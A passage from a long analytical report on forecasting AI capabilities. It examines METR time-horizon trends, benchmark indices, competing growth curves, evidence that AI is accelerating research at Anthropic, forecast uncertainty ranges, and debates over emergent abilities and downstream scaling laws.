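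METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings. The interval is this wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In the earlier example, a forecaster started from 12 hours and reached a 2,000-hour horizon in mid-2030, at seven months per doubling. Starting from 5 hours moves the date to early 2031, and starting from 66 hours moves it to the end of 2028. A forecaster can reduce this error by starting from the fitted line, which averages over many models, instead of from one model's estimate.

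Adding longer tasks to the suite narrows the interval around the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit was 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one, which has about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more. But long tasks are expensive to time, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 in the new suite. If the experts who estimated the rest tend to guess twice the true time, the newest models' horizons come out up to one doubling too long, while older models' horizons hardly change. Measured growth would then be faster than actual growth, or slower if the experts guess too low.

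Saturation also makes the results depend more on the analyst's choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in METR's fitting procedure lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the day it published a figure for Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the chart before the November update.

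### Joining many benchmarks into one index

To deal with saturation, Epoch AI combines existing benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead of writing one very long suite. A new benchmark can then take over when models master an old one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. It resembles item response theory, a set of techniques from educational testing that estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Examiners can use it to compare pupils who sat different exams, as long as enough other pupils sat both.

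Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

When C equals D, the score is 50%. If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, k is large, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. A computer searches for the values of C, D and k that best reproduce all the known scores at once. This study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

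The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the gaps between them, and so the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling every C and D while halving every k also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its k to one. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index stretches the scale to make the numbers easier to read.

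Capability at the frontier has risen along a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To say what a unit means in practice, Ho and colleagues compared the scores with METR's horizons. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median was 62% of the variation. By this formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies horizons by 7.6 a year, which is a doubling time of about four months. The paper's main text gives about five.

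Extending the line to October 2028 gives a capability of about 4.4, which the formula converts to about 1,900 hours. This is close to the working year in the earlier example, and the line reaches it more than a year sooner than the seven-month doubling time predicted. The forecast is still rough, because the top of Ho and colleagues' interval for the 2028 horizon is more than eleven times the bottom.

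The close match supports METR's trend somewhat, because most of the benchmarks in the index are not based on how long tasks take people. But converting ECI scores into hours carries over the errors in METR's hours. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to the horizons METR had published by 2025, and METR later raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. No one can check the formula at hundreds of hours, because METR has no reliable measurements in that range. Naam's complaint about overstated projections also applies to these converted horizons.

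Ho and colleagues think the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models do well on them. It also gives each model a single score, although models have different strengths. Claude models do better than their overall score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that companies optimise for different things.

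### Whether growth is exponential depends on the unit

Ho and colleagues' capability scores rise linearly over time, while METR's time horizons for the same models grow exponentially. These results are consistent because the conversion formula turns a linear rise in score into exponential growth in horizon. Benchmark scores mainly show how models rank, and any rescaling that preserves the order fits that ranking equally well. The table shows four OpenAI models on three such scales. The horizons come from Ho and colleagues' formula, and the last column comes from the simple rule p = 2^(−t/h).

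| Model | Capability score | Time horizon | Chance of completing a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 0.002% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 0.3% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 79% |

The three columns are different measures of the same progress. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the capability score rises by two-thirds, the horizon grows 48-fold, and the chance of completing a one-hour task goes from almost nothing to 79%. That chance can never pass 100%, so its growth follows an S-shape. Someone who says that AI is improving exponentially is using the horizon as the measure.

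Choosing between capability scores and time horizons doesn't change the forecast date if the forecaster also converts the threshold, because a straight line through the scores and an exponential curve through the corresponding horizons are the same trend in different units. The unit matters when the forecaster assumes that growth will stay regular, since growth can be regular on one scale and irregular on another. So far, growth has been fairly regular when measured by the logarithm of human time, but past data can't establish that this will continue.

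When a model's horizon doubles, it can do longer single tasks, but this does not mean it has become twice as intelligent or twice as valuable. The value of doing longer tasks depends on how much of a job consists of long tasks that nobody can break into short ones.

METR argues for measuring task difficulty in human time because, unlike a bare capability score, it ties the scale to something outside the tests. This works only if tasks that take people longer are harder for AI by a consistent amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 models and all 228 tasks. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but they fitted the shape of the curve to the data. Their versions predicted models' success on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, with the clearest gains for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

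The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

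Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each model an ability score, which they then convert into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on its tasks, with labels in minutes and hours that are somewhat wrong in the middle of the range. This criticism weakens the trend less than it weakens the usual reading of any one point, such as "this model can do 15-minute tasks".

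The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, which is the more serious problem for forecasts because the curve could take any shape there. The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes covers a 15-fold range, or 3.9 doublings. If a similar stretch lies between 30 and 2,000 hours, models could cross it quickly and reach the threshold up to 27 months sooner than a seven-month doubling time implies. A steep stretch would delay them.

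### Objections to the tasks and the people

Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks behind the METR graph are poor stand-ins for what knowledge workers do, and that the people METR timed were too few and too unrepresentative to show how long tasks take people in general.

METR concedes much of Witkin's objection to the tasks, since ordinary work tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score. In its original study, models did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR also reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. The objection therefore weakens forecasts about jobs much more than the claim that horizons on this kind of task have grown exponentially.

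METR says the people it timed are professionals in the relevant fields with about five years' experience on average, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR thinks their times are probably too long because they start each task with little context. That would make every horizon too long as well, at least if the standard is an experienced employee.

But an error that multiplies all human times by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how far this keeps errors in the human times from affecting the doubling time. METR treats each human time as exact, even when it is based on a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by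 less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. METR's method leaves out failed human attempts, so a task that most people failed can look as short as one that everyone finished. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

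A bias that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people tended to do the harder tasks. If they did, METR's times for long tasks are too short compared with its times for short ones, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports. Witkin's doubts about the sample are a good reason to distrust any single horizon, but correcting the sample would not eliminate the growth and could increase it.

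### Why horizons might grow exponentially

A trend is safer to extend if there is a known reason for its shape. One explanation is that long tasks consist of many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability q, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is qⁿ. At 99% per step, a model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. It has the same chance of finishing 138 steps at 99.5%, and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate doubles this horizon, the number of steps a model has an even chance of finishing, so improvements that look tiny on a short test make a large difference on a long one.

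This arithmetic gives the same exponential decay that *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* compares with METR's curve, and the decay summarised the results about as well as the curve did. But repeated runs of the same model contradict the assumption that every step carries the same independent risk of failure. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under that assumption, all six runs would agree on only 3% to 7% of such tasks. GPT-5 evidently failed many tasks because they contained something it could not do, not because of bad luck. Models can also notice and repair their mistakes, which the formula does not allow for.

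Even if the formula is roughly right, it does not explain why the error rate should keep halving. By this formula, the risk of a fatal mistake per minute of human work fell from 18% for GPT-4, which has a 3.5-minute horizon, to 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon. Horizons will keep doubling every seven months only if developers keep halving that risk at the same pace.

Time horizons may grow exponentially because developers fix the most common failures first. Suppose one kind of mistake causes half of all failures, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Each fix then halves the remaining failures, and a developer who makes fixes at a steady rate doubles the horizon at a steady rate. If there are instead many rare kinds of failure of similar frequency, each fix removes a small share of the total, and horizons grow much more slowly until few kinds are left. The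 all-or-nothing results fit the idea that models fail in particular ways that a developer could find and fix, but they do not show how common each kind of failure is, and the exponential growth depends on that.

Growth in training data could also explain the growth in time horizons. Epoch AI estimates that datasets grow 2.7-fold a year, which means they double every 8.4 months, close to the seven-month doubling time METR found for horizons. This match is weak evidence because training compute, revenue and the stock of chips have also grown exponentially and would track horizons about as well. The uneven strengths that Ho and colleagues found are slightly stronger evidence, since they suggest that what a company trains its models on affects which tasks they do well. If data is the main cause, horizons should grow fastest in fields like programming, where labs can produce new practice tasks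 and check the answers automatically.

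## Whether the curve is exponential, and for how long

Steady bug-fixing or growing training data could explain why time horizons have doubled regularly, but neither is a reason to expect the doubling to last until 2030. The date formula assumes it will. Growth could instead slow towards a ceiling or speed up, and all three kinds of curve look much the same in the early years.

### Three curves that start alike

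The date formula uses an exponential curve, x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/D), whose doubling time D stays constant. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It begins almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling, K:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/D))

While x is small compared with K, the two formulas give nearly the same values. The logistic curve is steepest at its inflection point, where x is half the ceiling K. Each month adds more than the previous month until that point, and less afterward.

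Growth is superexponential if the doubling time itself shrinks. In a simple version, each doubling takes a fixed fraction s less time than the one before, so n doublings take

t = D × (1 − (1 − s)^n) / s.

Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one takes 7.4 doublings. If the first doubling takes seven months and the doubling time stays constant, that is 52 months. It would be 38 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the last (s = 10%), and 72 months if each took 10% more. After two doublings, though, the faster and slower cases are only six weeks apart.

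A ceiling is even harder to detect while the curve is still far below it. A logistic curve that has reached 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential it first followed, and the two percentages stay equal as the curve rises. With a seven-month doubling time, a 10% shortfall is a delay of about one month. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom, so nobody could detect a shortfall that small from a single measurement. The table shows how much the ceiling matters for the 2,000-hour milestone.

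| Ceiling | Shortfall from the exponential at 12 hours | Wait from 12 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 52 months |
| 20,000 hours | 0.06% | 53 months |
| 4,000 hours | 0.3% | 59 months |
| 2,200 hours | 0.5% | 76 months |
| 1,000 hours | 1.2% | never |

METR's original study compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves, and the exponential fitted the time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than the others. METR calls a logistic curve a poor fit because it has seen no slowdown, and warns that small differences in early data can give very different ceilings. The lack of a slowdown is a good reason to reject a low ceiling, but a logistic curve with a ceiling of 20,000 hours would fit the same data about as well as an exponential.

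### A forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and concluded that the inflection point was on 6 June 2025. They used 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27 on these models, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

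The comparison favours the logistic curve mostly because of how the two curves were fitted and scored, rather than because of its shape. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally at five minutes and at two hours. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a 10% error at two hours counts more than a 100% error at five minutes, and the last few models largely determine their curve. They then scored both curves using the kind of error that only their curve was fitted to minimise. They acknowledge that this is unfair, and that they tested their curve on the same data they used to fit it.

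The preprint's date for the inflection implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. The longest horizon METR had measured by June 2025 was o3's, at 94 minutes on the task suite of the time, which puts the ceiling at a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the preprint's data, scored 4 hours 49 minutes on that suite, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. That one noisy estimate could be a fluke, but on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it has put at 12 hours since correcting its calculations in March. o3's horizon is longer on the new suite, which raises the implied ceiling to about four hours, and even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above that.

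Ge and colleagues also offered a more elaborate model, in which capability is the product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part represents what a model can do without reasoning at length, and the second part represents the gain from training it to reason. Each follows its own logistic curve, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential, which has a seven-month doubling time, until about July 2026 and then flattens. Opus 4.6 exceeded both forecasts, reaching a 12-hour time horizon more than a year earlier than METR's exponential predicted. This result is evidence against the steady exponential as well as the plateau.

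The idea behind the two-part model holds up better than the dates it predicts. If five technologies each grow at the same exponential rate and their effects multiply, capability grows at five times the rate it would with one. Each technology that levels off removes a fifth of the original growth rate, and capability stops growing once all five have leveled off. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They leave open whether another advance as large as reasoning will sustain the trend, and they describe continued exponential growth as plausible too.

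### Using a trend's age to predict how long it will last

The blogger Scott Alexander responded to this paper in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). He accepts that every exponential trend ends, but objects to assuming that it will end around the time the forecast is made. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters did the same for new solar power, but both trends continued for years. He also gives an example of a real plateau, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

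Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it. For a trend that nobody understands, he proposes Lindy's law, by which a process should last about as long again as it has lasted already. The argument treats the present as a random moment in the life of the trend. If the trend is a years old, the probability that it lasts at least another y years is then

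P = a / (a + y).

Setting y equal to a gives 50%, so the trend's median remaining life equals its present age. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and gets a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The same formula gives a 38% chance that it ends within the 52 months of the worked example.

This is a useful reply to anyone who expects every exponential curve to plateau soon, but it is little help in predicting dates. For a seven-year-old trend, the formula's 90% range for the remaining life runs from about four months to 133 years. The result also depends on when the trend began, which Alexander takes to be the last time it changed shape. If reasoning models changed it in late 2024, the present trend is a little over two years old and has an even chance of changing again within about the same length of time. That change could be a further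 acceleration, so even if we correctly predicted that the trend would break, we still wouldn't know whether the milestone would come late.

We also know some of what affects AI growth. Planned data centres make an immediate stop less likely than the formula suggests, and the cost of training runs also makes growth at the present rate into the late 2030s less likely. Alexander selected his examples of failed plateau forecasts, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. Measuring that would require counting the successful ones too.

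### Whether progress has sped up

Predicting unseen data is a harder test of a curve than fitting past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this test in April on eight curves and four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two measures that Epoch built, one from mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning programming tasks. In the formulas below, y is the value of the measure and t is time. On the METR measure, a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon itself.

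| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a new rate, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Possibly a new rate from some date |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A slowly rising rate |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A steadily rising rate |
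| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | A rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value at t₀ |

Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Averaged over those three, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But on any single measure, several of the other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. These curves imply very different results for 2030, and testing six-month predictions can't show which is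 right.

Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

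### A jump or a new rate

Forecasters need to know how much of the acceleration was a one-time jump and how much was a lasting change in the growth rate. Suppose horizons were doubling every seven months when reasoning models arrived. One forecaster thinks the new method immediately multiplied horizons by eight and left the doubling time unchanged. Another thinks there was no jump, but the doubling time halved to 3.5 months. After 21 months, both expect horizons 64 times as long as at the start. If the best model then has a 12-hour horizon, the first forecaster expects a 2,000-hour horizon in another 52 months and the second expects it in 26.

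More measurements along the way would help distinguish a one-time jump from a higher growth rate, because a jump puts most of the gain at the beginning. But labs spread a new method over several releases, and the resulting series of small jumps looks like a higher rate.

The faster rate could also be real but temporary. Reinforcement learning could produce a temporary speedup while its share of training compute is still rising. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then every seven months again, the two fast years would add 3.4 extra doublings. Every later milestone would then arrive two years earlier than the old trend predicts, even though the speedup had ended. Extending the fast trend past the end of the speedup would give dates that are too early.

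### The acceleration inside Anthropic

AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors, which is another reason to expect a lasting change in the rate of progress. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after spending 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement, as thezvi quotes it, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

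METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7-times speed-up Anthropic reported alongside its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. Someone looking only at public models, thezvi grants, could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress.

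Toby Ord reads the scores similarly. According to 80,000 Hours podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain leaves a speed-up of only 1.4 times. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out in reply that the scores were the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted, rather than the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a speed-up of about two times.

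METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. If the old rate is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and the public can examine little of the evidence behind it. The timing fits this explanation, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. In informal Slack polls, staff said the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence.

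AI can make someone's own work 12 times faster while speeding up their company much less. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half goes to things AI doesn't affect, such as waiting for experiments to run. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its former time, so it is 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would only be twice as fast.

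The apparent acceleration may have other causes. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with the leading labs, and reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict METR's, since METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, and money can buy other inputs too. METR also said that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look fast by comparison.

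The public version omits most of the evidence that could settle the matter. Anthropic had the right to redact what it considered sensitive. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists among the redactions the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms, and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. His reason is believable, but outsiders still have to take the 80% largely on trust. The evidence for a speed-up is much stronger than the public evidence for its cause.

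The index may also misjudge how much faster progress has become. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caution that the acceleration may be limited to tasks a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less. But benchmarks can also miss a large advance. Rodriguez reports from METR that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not risen much faster in the period when models began to solve Millennium Prize Problems.

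### What feedback does to the doubling time

If better models speed up research, each doubling of capability can shorten the wait for the next. But each doubling may also need more research than the last, because developers solve the easier problems first. A simple formula combines the two effects:

next doubling time = present doubling time × (1 + h) / (1 + g)

Here g is the increase in research speed from one doubling of capability, and h is the increase in the research needed for the next doubling. If g and h are equal, the doubling time stays constant, however much AI contributes to research, and going from 12 to 2,000 hours takes 52 months. If g is 20% and h is 10%, the doubling time shrinks by about 8% at each step, and the same growth takes 40 months. If g is 10% and h is 20%, it takes 70 months.

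We cannot calculate g or h from METR's study. It estimates how much faster progress at Anthropic has become, but a single change in speed does not show how much the next doubling will add. Even if AI contributes more and more to progress, the curve might not bend upwards, because growth in spending and chips will probably slow in the early 2030s and AI's help might only offset that slowdown.

METR looked for shortages of compute, data or new algorithms that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

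Rodriguez describes what could follow if the speed-up kept growing: two years of progress in one year, then in six months, then in three, then in six weeks. The total time, 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 months and so on, never exceeds 24 months, so the curve implies unlimited progress within two years. Progress can't really become infinite, so a superexponential curve of this kind has to fail before the date when it reaches infinity, although it could be accurate for several doublings first. Anyone using one has to add a ceiling or something else that slows growth, and the early data are as little help in estimating that ceiling as they are for a logistic curve.

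Forecasts based on feedback therefore vary widely. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa described an eight-parameter model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. In November, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended Anthropic's internal figures and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027, as thezvi reports. Todd had nine more months of evidence, and he and Kwa may define automation slightly differently, but a gap of about five years is large for forecasts made in the same year.

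### From one date to a range

Even without a ceiling or feedback, a forecaster should give a range of dates. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how wide such a range should be in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using the costs of 53 technologies. They model the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. Applied to time horizons, the model is

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + μ + nₜ

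where y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, μ is the drift, meaning the average number of doublings a year, and n is that year's random surprise. In a random walk, a disappointing year is not made up later. The next year's growth starts from wherever the last one ended, so surprises accumulate.

If the surprises are independent and have a standard deviation of σ doublings, and the forecaster estimates the drift from m years of data, the standard deviation of the forecast error after τ years is

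σ × √(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term inside the root comes from accumulated surprises. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecaster looks. Farmer and Lafond tested a version of the model in which surprises partly carry over into the following year. When they made forecasts from past dates and compared them with what happened, the errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the model predicted.

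For time horizons, σ = 1 is a reasonable round number. METR's doubling times correspond to 1.9 doublings a year for 2019 to 2025 and 4.1 a year for models since 2024, so a year that beats or misses the average by one doubling would not be unusual. With seven years of data, the forecast error then has a standard deviation of 1.1 doublings after one year and 2.5 after four, and an error of 2.5 doublings makes the predicted horizon almost six times too long or too short.

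The table applies this to the time needed to reach a 2,000-hour horizon, starting from 12 hours in February 2026. Each range runs from the date when the top of the horizon's 80% band reaches 2,000 hours to the date when the bottom does.

| Doubling time | Years of data | σ | Central date | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 | 1 | mid-2030 | late 2028 to spring 2033 |
| 7 months | 7 | 2 | mid-2030 | early 2028 to early 2040 |
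| 131 days | 3 | 1 | autumn 2028 | late 2027 to spring 2030 |

Doubling σ moves the early end of the range forward by less than a year and the late end back by about seven. The late end moves more because the error has longer to grow on a slow path, where the milestone is further away. The forecaster also has to choose how much history to use. A long record gives a better estimate of the average rate, but that rate may be out of date. Using only recent data reflects the recent acceleration but makes the drift less certain.

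All three ranges assume that the drift stays the same, that the 12-hour starting point is exact, and that horizons have no ceiling. If a forecaster using the first row gives a 10% chance that horizons level off below 2,000 hours, the early end of the range moves by less than a month. But the range no longer has a late end, because the forecaster can't be 90% sure that the milestone will have arrived by any date.

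## Why an overall trend does not date a particular capability

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how time horizons would grow could not say from that alone when a model will pick a good research question or drive a car through a snowstorm. Predicting those dates also requires the third premise, that each capability appears when the overall measure reaches a known value.

An overall trend is some guide to particular capabilities, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues' single score for each model predicts its time horizon fairly well. But an average is least informative about skills that are far from average, and people mostly want dates for skills that models don't yet have.

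### Steady loss and sudden skills

Pretraining loss is an average over all the tokens in a test text, and any one skill affects only a few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is predictable only to someone who knows organic chemistry. When a model learns the subject, its loss on those tokens might fall from 5 to 0.5, raising the probability it gives to the correct token from under 1% to 61%. The average loss would fall by only 0.00045, which is about a fiftieth of the typical yearly improvement in OpenAI's models before 2026 and too small to notice on the loss curve. The curve could look smooth even if a model learned every skill suddenly, as long as there were thousands of small skills and it learned them at different times.

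In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called these jumps emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example was a test of short sums, such as three-digit addition. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³, five times as much, so even this simple skill had no fixed compute threshold. With training compute doubling every five and a half months, a fivefold difference in the threshold moves the date by more than a year.

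Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from harsh scoring. If a test gives credit only when every digit of an answer is right, one mistake ruins the result, as in a long task, so small gains in accuracy per digit can become large gains in score. The table shows this for a ten-digit answer.

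| Accuracy per digit | Wrong digits on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

A researcher who counts wrong digits sees steady progress down the table, but one who counts only perfect answers sees almost none until accuracy per digit passes 70%. The model in the first row would usually get no perfect answers on a test of 100 problems. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tests came from two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct choice first.

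Graded scores help forecasters somewhat, because they can show a skill improving while the pass rate is still zero. But many milestones are all-or-nothing, since a program with one fatal bug doesn't run and a proof with one false step is invalid. To predict a date for such a milestone from a graded score, a forecaster must know how many steps have to succeed together. That number is obvious for a ten-digit answer, but nobody knows it for designing a drug, where some steps are also harder than others.

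Later work has also found jumps that persist under graded scoring. In 2024, for example, Du and colleagues reported that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this literature, concludes that choosing the scoring method carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it.

### How often results follow the loss

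Researchers call the tasks that people want a model for "downstream" because they come after pretraining. A downstream scaling law is a formula that predicts a large model's score on such a task from the losses and scores of small models. If these laws worked for most tasks, premise 3 would be fairly well supported, because a forecaster could work out the loss at which a skill should appear and then estimate when models will reach it.

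*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. The others included tasks where skill appeared suddenly and tasks with inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a U-shaped pattern, in which performance declines with scale and then recovers. Someone who extrapolated from the decline alone would predict that models will never learn the task.

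Models may still improve on the other 61% of tasks, but small models are a poor guide to when and how fast that will happen. More troubling for forecasters, Lourie and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment can completely change the trend. Two careful teams could therefore study the same skill and get different forecasts.

Pretraining loss does seem to be a dependable guide to capabilities when the training data stays the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. A well-run experiment can keep the data fixed, but labs keep changing it between commercial models, which are the ones forecasters need to compare. Reinforcement learning also adds skills that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

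*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* proposes replacing the fixed formulas with a neural network trained to predict the scores from more information than compute or loss. This might predict scores on tasks whose curves have odd shapes, but it can't help much with a skill that no one has written a test for.

### Different fields, different clocks

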